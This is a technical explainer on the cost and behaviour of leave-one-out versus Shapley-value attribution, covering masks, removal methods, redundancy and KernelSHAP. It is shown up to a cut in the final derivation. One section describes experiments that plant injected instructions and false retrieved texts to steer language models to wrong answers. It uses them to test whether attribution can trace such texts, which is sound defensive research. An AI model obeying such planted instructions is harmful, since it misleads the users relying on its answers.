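# Shapley-value attribution from sampled masks and leave-one-out attribution: what each costs and when the estimate is determined

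## Features, masks and model evaluations

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output on a given input by assigning a number to each part of the input, or to each component inside the model, to express how much it contributed to that output. Many of these methods remove a part, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods of this kind in *Explaining by Removing*. Leave-one-out attribution removes one part at a time. Methods based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, remove many different combinations of parts. Each removal requires another run of the model, so the compute needed for an attribution depends largely on the number of runs.

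### Features

A feature is one unit that receives a score. The choice of unit depends on the model and on what the user wants to know.

In a table, the natural choice of feature is a column. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age is one feature, and its score measures how much the person's age raised or lowered the prediction.

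In a prompt, the unit can be a passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify the parts of a prompt that led a language model to its response. It mostly splits the text into sentences, though documents, paragraphs or single words would also work. One of its prompts, about the weather in Antarctica, has 98 sentences.

A feature can also be part of the model itself. A neuron, for example, is a unit in one of the model's layers that computes a single number, its activation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the 229,376 to 350,208 neurons in each of several language models to find those responsible for a given task. They also scored coarser units, which were attention heads (which move information between tokens) and whole blocks of neurons. Each model had only 234 to 1,188 of these coarser units.

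We write d for the number of features and N for the full set of them. In the examples, d ranges from a handful of columns to a third of a million neurons, so a method that is practical for small d may take too much compute for large d.

### Masks and the value function

A mask is a vector of d zeros and ones that marks each feature as kept (1) or removed (0). With d = 3, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps features 1 and 3 and removes feature 2. A mask can also be written as the set of features it keeps, here S = {1, 3}. The full mask keeps every feature, so S = N, and the empty mask keeps none. Since each feature is either kept or removed, there are 2^d masks.

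The value function v(S) is the scalar output of the model when only the features in S are kept. Computing v(S) for one mask is one evaluation. Most models return many numbers, so the user has to choose one. For a classifier, it is usually the score of a single class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability of the model's original response, which is recomputed for each mask without generating a new response. One can also use the model's error on a known correct answer. The scores then show which features made the prediction better or worse, rather than which made it higher or lower.

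Covert and colleagues set two conditions for a proper removal. With all features kept, v(N) must equal the model's original output. And v(S) must not depend on the values of the features outside S. A method can easily break the second condition by accident. For example, some image methods remove a region by blurring it, but something as large as a mountain is still recognizable after blurring, so the model still has access to information the method was meant to remove.

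### Ways of removing a feature

Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so removing a feature means putting another value in its place. The census model needs a value in every column, and a network's next layer needs a number from every neuron.

The simplest filler is a fixed baseline, a reference input such as all zeros or the column averages, from which the removed features take their values. One evaluation then takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). However, the baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that has columns for height, weight and gender, and an all-zeros baseline. If the table codes male as 0, a male person's gender column gets a score of 0. If the table codes male as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, the same person with the same prediction gets a score of −10 for that column. Using column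 averages as the baseline fixes this problem, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female, a value that occurs nowhere in the data.

Averaging avoids the dependence on a single reference. Take B rows of background data, fill the removed columns from each row in turn, run the model on all B hybrids and average the outputs:

v(S) = (1/B) × the sum, over the B rows, of the model's output with S from the input and the rest from the row.

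Each evaluation now takes B forward passes instead of one. The documentation of SHAP, the best-known software library for Shapley-value attribution, recommends using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a short summary of the data made by clustering for larger ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, used 1,000 rows per mask in their experiments. The number of forward passes can therefore be a thousand times the number of evaluations.

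Background rows don't depend on the kept features, so a hybrid input may combine a tall adult's height with a toddler's weight, describing a person unlike any in the model's training data. Conditional sampling instead draws the removed features from their distribution given the kept ones, so v(S) is the model's expected output for inputs that share the kept values. This is harder because the conditional distribution is seldom known and has to be estimated with another statistical model. It still requires averaging over many samples, so it doesn't reduce the number of forward passes.

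A model that only adds two columns shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose the columns are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). With a large background sample, the values are as follows.

| Features kept | v(S), background rows | v(S), conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| column 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| column 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
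| both | 2 | 2 |

Under conditional sampling, knowing that column 1 equals 1 makes 0.9 the best guess for column 2, which gives 1.9. The two definitions agree when the columns are independent, but a small correlation is enough to make them differ. In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, Aas and colleagues found that background averaging did worse than all of their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against the exact conditional values, so the test shows how quickly the definitions diverge but not which one a user should want. Chen and colleagues point out a drawback of conditional sampling, which is that it spreads credit among correlated features, so a column the model never uses can receive a score.

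Masked text can be deleted, because a language model accepts prompts of different lengths. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of the removed sentences and mention a placeholder as the alternative. Deletion takes one forward pass per evaluation and needs no background data, but it shifts the positions of all later tokens and can remove the noun a pronoun refers to.

Removing a neuron means overwriting its activation while the model runs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) lists four replacement values: zero (the most common choice), the neuron's mean over a dataset, its activation on another input, or its most frequent value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a constant optimised to do as little damage as possible. Computing a mean over a dataset may take thousands of runs (20,000 samples in that paper), but it is done only once. Each evaluation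 then takes one forward pass, whereas the average over background rows must be recomputed for each mask.

The choice of filler does not always change a conclusion. Li and Subramani overwrote with zeros, repeated their experiments with means, and reached the same findings about how circuits (the sets of components responsible for a task) differ between tasks. But those findings concern whole sets of components, and individual scores are more sensitive to the filler. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. A comparison of two attribution methods is therefore fair only if both use the same v. Otherwise, a difference in the scores may come entirely from the filler.

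### Additivity and interaction

A value function v is additive if each feature i adds a fixed amount a_i regardless of which other features are present. The value of a set S of features is then v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} a_i.

If a prompt has two passages, and v is 1 with neither, 3 with only the first and 4 with only the second, then the first passage adds 2 on its own and the second adds 3. If v is additive, it equals 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 with both. Any difference from 6 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one passage depends on whether the other is present. If the two passages state the same fact, v might stay at 4 with both, because the first adds nothing once the second is there. The interaction is then 4 − 6 = −2. If each passage holds half of the information needed, v might rise to 9, an interaction of +3.

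When v is additive, a_i is the only sensible score for feature i. Attribution becomes contentious when features interact. The −2 or the +3 belongs to the pair, so a method that returns one number per feature has to account for it in the individual scores, and leave-one-out and the Shapley value do this differently.

Whether v is additive depends on the masking method and the output scale as well as the model. The two-column model above is a plain sum, and with background rows its value function is additive (1 + 1 = 2). With conditional sampling it has an interaction of 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.8, which comes entirely from the correlation in the data. To see the effect of scale, suppose a response has a probability of 0.5 without either of two passages, and each passage multiplies the odds by 9. Adding one passage raises the probability to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, but adding the other then raises it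 by only about 0.09. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), each passage adds the same 2.2, so there is no interaction.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert probabilities to log-odds before fitting their scores, chiefly because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In the Antarctica example, two of the 98 sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Real value functions can therefore be close to additive, at least in places, but this is not guaranteed for other prompts.

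### Forward and backward passes

In a forward pass through a neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. For attribution, each forward pass produces one number for one mask (or one of the B numbers that go into the average).

A backward pass starts from that output and works through the layers in reverse, applying the chain rule to the values computed in the forward pass. It produces the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so it yields d numbers where a forward pass yields one. These derivatives can't replace model outputs, because a derivative gives the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves very slightly, and removing a feature is seldom a slight change. Backward passes also need a model with useful derivatives. The census model of Chen and colleagues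 has none, because it is an ensemble of decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, counted arithmetic operations and found that a backward pass typically takes about twice as many as a forward pass, with a range from one to three times. The ratio is about two because backpropagation does two matrix multiplications in a layer where the forward pass does one. It computes the derivative with respect to the layer's weights and the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains the ratio the same way.

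These figures are for training, however. Attribution doesn't need the derivatives with respect to the weights, and software that skips them roughly halves the work. The ratios near three come from updating the weights in small batches, which attribution doesn't do. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes is therefore a conservative estimate, and one backward pass gives all d derivatives, however large d is. By contrast, overwriting neurons one at a time in the largest of Li and Subramani's models would take 350,208 forward passes for a single input.

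### The number of masks

Evaluating every mask is practical only when d is small. In the course notes *SHAP Computation*, Sankaran (2026) estimates the time needed for a table with 10 columns. Explaining 100 predictions, with 1,024 masks per prediction and 100 background rows per mask, takes about ten million forward passes, or roughly three hours at one millisecond each. Each additional column doubles that time. The 98 sentences on Antarctica have about 3 × 10^29 masks, and for 350,208 neurons the number of masks has more than 105,000 digits.

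Any practical method evaluates only a tiny share of the 2^d masks. It nearly always includes the full mask and the empty mask, because the total change to be explained is v(N) − v(empty set). Let m be the number of other masks sampled. The remaining questions are which m masks to evaluate and how large m must be for the evaluations to determine the d scores.

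## What leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both start from the marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S that doesn't contain it. This is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the output when i is added to S. If features interact, the marginal contribution of i depends on S, so it matters that leave-one-out uses only one set while the Shapley value uses every set that doesn't contain i.

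### The two formulas

The leave-one-out score of feature i is its marginal contribution to the set of all other features:

ℓ_i = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

Leave-one-out takes d + 1 evaluations to score all d features, one for the full mask and one for each mask with a single feature missing. It involves no sampling, so the scores are exact for the chosen v.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951. In attribution, the players are the features and the payoff they share is v(N) − v(∅). Suppose the features join one at a time, starting from the empty set. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i joins, over all d! possible orders.

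This average over orders can also be a sum over sets. The members of S come before i, and all other features after it, in |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because each of the two groups can come in any order among themselves. Dividing by d! gives the weight of S:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum has 2^(d−1) terms, one for each set that excludes i. Feature i is equally likely to take any of the d positions in the order, so the sets of each size have a total weight of 1/d. The only set of size d − 1 is N∖{i}, so its weight is 1/d, and the marginal contribution of i to this set is the leave-one-out score. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature sets and 1/3 for the pair. In the prompt with 98 sentences, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1/98, and the rest of the Shapley value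 comes from smaller sets.

The empty set also has weight 1/d. Its term is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of the feature on its own.

### How each score divides an interaction

To see where the two scores differ, we can split v into interactions. Any value function has the form

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{T ⊆ S, T ≠ ∅} w(T)

Here w({i}) is the effect of feature i alone, w({i, j}) is the interaction of a pair, and w(T) for a larger set is whatever the smaller sets inside T leave unexplained. In these terms, the scores are

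ℓ_i = Σ_{T ∋ i} w(T)  and  φ_i = Σ_{T ∋ i} w(T) / |T|

Removing i from the full set removes every interaction that involves i, so leave-one-out assigns the full w(T) to each member of T. When elements are added in a random order, the interaction of T appears only when the last member of T joins. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value divides w(T) equally among them.

In the previous section's example, v is 1 with neither passage, 3 with only the first and 4 with only the second. If v is 4 with both, the interaction is −2. Leave-one-out gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the first passage and 3 − 2 = 1 for the second, while the Shapley values are 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2. If v is 9 with both, the interaction is +3. Leave-one-out gives 5 and 6, and the Shapley values are 3.5 and 4.5.

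If v is additive, every w(T) with more than one feature is 0, and both scores equal a_i, the fixed amount that feature i adds. There is then no reason to do the extra computation for Shapley values. With two features, equal scores also imply that v is additive. With three or more, they don't, because interactions can cancel. For example, suppose v is 0 with at most one of three features, 2 with any two and 3 with all three. Both methods give every feature a score of 1, even though v is not additive.

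### The axioms

Shapley proved that his value is the only scoring rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every set that excludes both, they get the same score.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes v gets a score of 0.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

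The proof starts with a value function v that equals c when every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change v, so they get 0. Features in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. By efficiency these scores sum to c, so each is c/|T|. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of functions like v, so linearity determines the scores for all of them.

Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null-feature property and linearity, but not efficiency. For the function in the proof, it gives c to every member of T, a total of c × |T|. Rescaling the scores to the right total breaks linearity, and it's impossible when all the scores are 0.

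Users need efficiency if they want to divide the whole change from v(∅) to v(N) among the features. They don't need it to find out what would happen after deleting one passage, because the effects of separate deletions don't have to sum to any particular total.

### Redundant features and jointly necessary features

The difference is clearest in a case with two features, where v is 0 when neither is present and 1 when both are. The table shows three ways v can get from 0 to 1.

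| Case | v with one feature | Interaction | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | +1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

When either feature alone is enough for an output of 1, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, as it would a feature the model ignores. If the features are added in random order, the first contributes 1 and the second 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. When both features are needed, removing either one drops the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The second feature added now contributes 1 and the first 0, so the Shapley values are again 1/2.

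So leave-one-out can miss redundant features entirely. But the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in all three rows, so you can't tell from them whether deleting one feature would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both extremes in prompts. If one text is an instruction to output a certain release date and another states that date, either is enough to produce the answer. If one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, the model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. With k such texts, each has a Shapley value of 1/k in either case, while leave-one-out gives each text 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

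### Tests on prompts with redundant texts

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each score finds texts they had planted. They ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the probability of the model's original output as the value function. In one set of tests, they inserted at five random places in a long document an instruction to give a specific wrong answer, then split the document into 100-word passages, which made roughly 100 to 200 features. In the other set, the features were 50 texts that a search had retrieved from a database for a question. They had added five false texts per question to that database. Any one of the planted texts was generally enough to produce the wrong answer.

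Each method returned the five texts with the highest scores. The table shows precision, the share of those five that were planted. The first three datasets are the long documents and the last three are the retrieved texts. For the sampled Shapley values, Wang and colleagues first used 5 random orders on the long documents and 10 on the retrieved texts, then repeated the tests with 20. The last column is for a method that scores each text by the probability of the output when that text is the whole context.

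| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | Shapley, 20 orders | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| QMSum | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NQ | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as the formulas imply it should when texts can replace one another. It still beat random guessing, which would score about 0.05 on the long documents and 0.1 on the retrieved texts. Three other models showed the same pattern on the long documents, with a precision of 0.15 to 0.36 for leave-one-out and 0.60 to 0.77 for the sampled Shapley values.

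This is strong evidence that leave-one-out misses redundancy, but weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular. Scoring each text alone did about as well as Shapley values from 20 orders, with only one evaluation per text. It did well because every planted text in this experiment is sufficient, so each text produces the full effect alone.

The text-alone score fails when texts work together. In a further test on GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues planted two texts that produced the wrong answer only together. On the long documents, the text-alone score found 14% of the planted passages, while their own method, which takes the highest of the text-alone, leave-one-out and Shapley scores, found 95%. They don't give figures for leave-one-out alone in this test, though by its formula it should do well. They also compared the three scores within their own search procedure, with one, three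 or five planted instructions, and none was best in every case.

Wang and colleagues also object to the averaging. With five interchangeable texts, a given text changes the output only when it comes first, which happens in a fifth of the orders, so averaging reduces an effect of 1 to 1/5. They therefore average only the largest 20% of a text's marginal contributions, which restores the score to 1 in this example. On NQ with five false texts, this change raised the precision of their Shapley-based search procedure from 0.78 to 0.90. The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and no longer sum to v(N) − v(∅).

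### A near-tie on ordinary text

Planted duplicates show how the scores behave under redundancy, but not how common redundancy is. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared the scores on standard question-answering data in which annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. Their value function v was a network with about 3 million parameters that rates how useful a set of sentences is for a question. They changed only the attribution method, so differences in v can't explain the result.

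The two methods ranked supporting sentences above irrelevant ones about equally often. On HotpotQA, the Shapley value did so in 78.35% of pairs and leave-one-out in 77.89%. On MS MARCO, the figures were 77.29% and 77.26%. Training had explicitly pushed the Shapley values of supporting sentences above those of the others, so if anything the setup favoured the Shapley value.

Another test measured how many of five relevant sentences hidden in a long text remained when only the top-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% was kept. Leave-one-out had an average recall of 0.685. Shapley values had 0.655 with 50 random orders, 0.687 with 500 and 0.688 with 1,000. With 50 orders, sampling error outweighed any benefit from averaging over more sets.

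The near-tie probably arises because supporting sentences in these datasets seldom repeat one another. To show what happens when they do, Chen, Hou and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence context for a question about the current dose of a painkiller and who had set it. Two sentences gave the dose and two named the person. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as it gave a sentence on hallway lighting, while their Shapley values were between 0.5 and 0.8. A sentence with no duplicate, saying that the old dose no longer applied, got 1.2 from leave-one-out and a Shapley value of 1.3.

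This example is designed to make leave-one-out fail, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs. Its value function is also much simpler than a language model, so the near-tie may not occur with a real model.

### Shapley values of features inside a model

A score can also differ from the effect of an intervention for reasons other than redundancy. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

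They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive, and used the SHAP library to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they increased one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself, at the last token, and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the measured effect was 0.279 for a probe with one hidden layer and 0.256 for a linear probe. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak. The sign of a feature's SHAP score didn't significantly predict the direction of its effect.

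The two sides of the comparison used different value functions, so this result does not show that the Shapley value failed. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions acted on the language model, which may use the features differently. Increasing a feature is also different from removing it.

The averaging in the Shapley value can't be the main problem, because leave-one-out on the linear probe would have produced the same correlation of 0.256. When removed features are filled in from background data, a linear probe has an additive value function, so its leave-one-out scores equal its Shapley values.

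Xie and Al-Moubayed also set individual features to zero in GPT-2, which amounts to leave-one-out on the language model. Among the features active in a given sentence, the size of the effect of zeroing a feature and the size of its SHAP score had an average rank correlation of 0.202 for the linear probe and 0.077 for the other. This comparison still mixes two models. A clean test would use the language model's own output as v for both scores.

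### The case for each score

The main argument for leave-one-out is that each score measures something definite, which is how much the output would change if we removed one feature and nothing else. Many machine learning researchers test the parts of a system in the same way. For example, in *ModelLens*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) used three objectives to train a system that recommends AI models for a given dataset, then retrained it three times, leaving out one objective each time. Its ranking score fell from 0.745 to 0.632, 0.703 or 0.728, depending on which objective was missing. A developer deciding whether to drop one objective needs these numbers.

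Leave-one-out correctly gives a duplicated passage a score of 0, since deleting only that passage changes nothing. The usual objection is that the method mishandles redundancy, but the error comes from reading the 0 as "this passage played no part". Someone who deletes every passage with a score of 0 may remove all the copies and lose the answer. Leave-one-out can't detect this because it never evaluates a mask with two features missing.

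The Shapley value does use such masks, so it gives duplicates credit. But it also relies on inputs very unlike the original. In the prompt with 98 sentences, half of the weight falls on sets that contain at most 48 of the other 97 sentences. A model's output on such fragments may be poor evidence of how it used the complete prompt. Hybrid table rows have the same problem. Leave-one-out can have it too, but its inputs stay much closer to the original.

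To discover that either of two passages suffices, we have to see what happens without both, so some distance from the original input is unavoidable. This justifies removing several features at once, but not giving every set size the same total weight. The equal weights come from the axioms, so the case for them depends on whether the user needs efficiency.

### Whether Shapley values identify the relevant features

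In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) object to exact Shapley values, so better sampling would not address their criticism. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing the values of those features guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

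One of their examples has two features, each 0 or 1. With its free parameter set to 1, the model's output is as follows.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Once feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. Let v(S) be the average output over the inputs that match (1, 1) on the features in S, with all four inputs equally likely. Then v is 0 for the empty set, 1 for feature 1 alone, 2 for feature 2 alone, and 1 for both. The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of 1 − 0 and 1 − 2, which is 0. The Shapley value of feature 2 is the average of 2 − 0 and 1 − 1, which is 1, so the irrelevant feature gets all the credit.

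Létoffé and colleagues prove that such problems can occur in classifiers with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features, and in models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones.

One can reply that the Shapley value is meant to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features, not to detect relevance in this sense. Learning that feature 2 equals 1 does raise the expected output from 0 to 2 when feature 1 is unknown. Feature 1 gets 0 because its two marginal contributions have opposite signs and cancel. If adding a feature never lowers v, such cancellation is impossible, and a Shapley value of 0 means that the feature never changes v. The criticism still applies when people read the scores as a ranking of which features mattered for this input, as they often do.

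Leave-one-out gives −1 and 0 in this example, so it picks out the right feature. With this v, it always gives an irrelevant feature a score of 0. The full set contains a minimal sufficient set, which can't include the irrelevant feature, so the other features still guarantee the output when it is removed. Any feature with a nonzero leave-one-out score is therefore relevant, but a relevant feature can also score 0. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one of two features equals 1, and the input is again (1, 1). Each feature is sufficient alone, so both are relevant. Leave-one-out gives both 0, while each has a Shapley value of 1/8.

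## How Shapley values are estimated from sampled masks

With more than a few dozen features, we can only estimate the Shapley value from a sample of the 2^d masks. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both do this. The difference in means is simpler, but it estimates a slightly different score, the Banzhaf value.

Suppose a prompt has three passages. Passages 1 and 2 state the same fact, and passage 3 matters only when that fact is present. Let v be 0 when the fact is missing, 6 when the prompt has the fact but not passage 3, and 18 when it has both. The Shapley values for the three passages are 5, 5 and 8, and the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 12.

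### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages each feature's marginal contributions over M random orders instead of all d! orders.

```
score[i] ← 0 for every feature i
repeat M times:
    draw a random order of the features
    S ← empty set;  before ← v(empty set)
    for each feature i in this order:
        add i to S
        after ← v(S)
        score[i] ← score[i] + (after − before) / M
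        before ← after
```

Suppose the first order is 3, 1, 2. Adding passage 3 to the empty prompt leaves v at 0, adding passage 1 raises it to 18, and adding passage 2 leaves it at 18. This order gives passages 1, 2 and 3 scores of 18, 0 and 0. Averaging the scores over all six possible orders gives the exact values of 5, 5 and 8.

One order runs through d + 1 masks, from the empty one to the full one, and gives one marginal contribution per feature. All orders share v(∅) and v(N), so each order requires d − 1 new evaluations. Estimating each feature separately would take two evaluations per marginal contribution, or 2d for one contribution per feature. An order needs about half as many because each new value is used twice, as the output after one feature joins and before the next one does.

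The scores from any single order sum to v(N) − v(∅), because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. *Shapley Values* (2025) extends this to features that fall into groups with no interactions between groups. A single order then gives the correct total for each group, so sampling error affects only how that total is split among the group's features.

As M grows, the scores converge to the Shapley values. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the number of orders. If the marginal contributions lie in a range of width r, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within ε of its true value once

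M ≥ (r² / 2ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

If v lies between 0 and 1, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For the 98 sentences on Antarctica, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes 1,655 orders, or about 160,000 evaluations. Doubling the number of sentences raises the number of orders only to 1,794, but each order then takes twice as many evaluations. The bound covers the least favourable v, so the error is usually much smaller.

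*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) uses a related scheme. It draws and evaluates one set S, then evaluates S again with one feature switched at a time, adding the feature if S lacks it and removing it if S has it. This takes d + 1 evaluations and compares all features against the same set, which helps when the user only wants the top few. If S is the full set, the result is exactly leave-one-out. To estimate Shapley values, the scheme averages the results over many sets drawn from a suitable distribution.

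### The Shapley value as a regression

KernelSHAP takes a less direct route. It looks for the additive function that best approximates v and uses the coefficients of that function as scores. The additive function is

u(S) = β_0 + Σ_{i∈S} β_i

If v has interactions, no choice of coefficients makes u equal v on every mask. Least squares is the standard way to choose the best approximation. We square the error v(S) − u(S) on each mask, so that positive and negative errors can't cancel, and choose the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squares. Fitting a single constant to a list of numbers this way gives their mean. In a weighted regression, we multiply each squared error by a weight before summing, so a mask with weight 2 counts as much as two masks with weight 1.

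Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau proved in 1988 that with the right weights, the best coefficients β_1, …, β_d are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the same weights for feature attribution, noticed the earlier result while writing their paper, and named the method Kernel SHAP. The weight of a mask that keeps s features is

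(d − 1) / (C(d,s) × s × (d − s))

Here C(d,s) is the number of masks of size s. The formula divides by zero at s = 0 and s = d, so the empty and full masks have infinite weight. In practice this means that u must match v exactly on both, which gives two constraints:

β_0 = v(∅)  and  β_1 + … + β_d = v(N) − v(∅)

The second constraint is efficiency. Some software enforces the constraints only approximately. For example, *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

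With three features, the formula gives all six remaining masks a weight of 1/3. The best fit for the example, shown in the table, has coefficients 5, 5 and 8.

| Passages kept | v(S) | u(S) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 1 and 3 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 | 13 | 5 |

The squared errors sum to 132. Any other three scores that total 18 give a larger sum. For example, 6, 6 and 6 give 144. The fit is poor for passage 3 alone, but the theorem doesn't require a good fit, so the coefficients are the Shapley values however strongly the features interact.

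Comparing two features i and k shows why these weights work. In the least-squares solution, β_i − β_k is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {k}) over all sets T that contain neither feature. Each difference gets the regression weight of a mask of size |T| + 1. In the example, β_3 − β_1 is the average of 0 − 6 (when T is empty) and 18 − 6 (when T contains passage 2), which is 3.

The difference between two Shapley values is an average of the same kind. If we collect the terms of the Shapley formula that contain v(S) for a mask of size s, we find that v(S) adds to the score of each kept feature with coefficient 1/(s × C(d,s)) and subtracts from the score of each removed feature with coefficient 1/((d − s) × C(d,s)). If S keeps i and removes k, its coefficient in φ_i − φ_k is therefore

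1/(s × C(d,s)) + 1/((d − s) × C(d,s)) = d / (C(d,s) × s × (d − s))

This is the regression weight times a constant, d/(d − 1). The regression therefore gives the correct difference between any two Shapley values, and the second constraint makes their sum correct.

### Why very small and very large masks weigh most

The same coefficients explain why the weights are largest for very small and very large sets. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, and at those sizes fewer sets share it. With 98 sentences, 98 masks keep one sentence and about 2.5 × 10^28 keep 49.

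The number of masks is only part of the reason. The extreme sizes also have more total weight: the weights of all masks of size s add up to (d − 1)/(s(d − s)), which is 1 for s = 1 but only 0.04 for s = 49. When a mask keeps a single sentence, any change from v(∅) is due to that sentence. Likewise, when a mask removes a single sentence, any change from the value with all sentences present is due to the removed one. When a mask keeps 49 sentences, the formula divides the value among all 49, so the mask provides little information about any one of them.

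LIME, an earlier and widely used attribution method, also fits an additive function to masked inputs, but its mask weights were chosen by judgement. Lundberg and Lee point out that, for this reason, its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

### Sampling masks and solving for the scores

Fitting the regression to all 2^d masks would be no cheaper than computing the Shapley values directly. KernelSHAP fits it to m sampled masks.

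```
evaluate v(empty set) and v(N)
repeat m times:
    draw a size s from 1 to d − 1,
        with probability proportional to 1 / (s(d − s))
    draw S at random from the masks of size s
    evaluate v(S)
find the β_1, ..., β_d that minimise the sum over the sampled S of
    (v(empty set) + sum of β_i for i in S − v(S))²
    subject to β_1 + ... + β_d = v(N) − v(empty set)
```

Drawing the mask size first avoids listing every mask. With 98 sentences, 9.8% of the draws keep just one sentence, 9.8% remove just one, and only 0.4% keep exactly 49.

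The masks are already drawn in proportion to their kernel weights, so the regression counts each draw equally; multiplying by the kernel again would apply the weights twice. Users can also draw masks from another distribution, as in leverage-score sampling, and then weight each mask by its kernel weight divided by its probability of being drawn.

A mask drawn three times is counted three times, though it needs to be evaluated only once. Olsen and Jullum (2024) object in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* that two masks of the same size can then have different weights purely by chance. They replace the counts with fixed weights that depend on the size of the mask and the number of draws. Their best variant needed 5% to 50% fewer masks than the SHAP library's implementation to reach the same accuracy.

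Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution of the sampled regression in closed form. Write each mask as a column vector z of zeros and ones, let **1** be the column vector of d ones, and compute two averages over the m draws:

Â = (1/m) Σ z zᵀ  and  b̂ = (1/m) Σ z (v(z) − v(∅))

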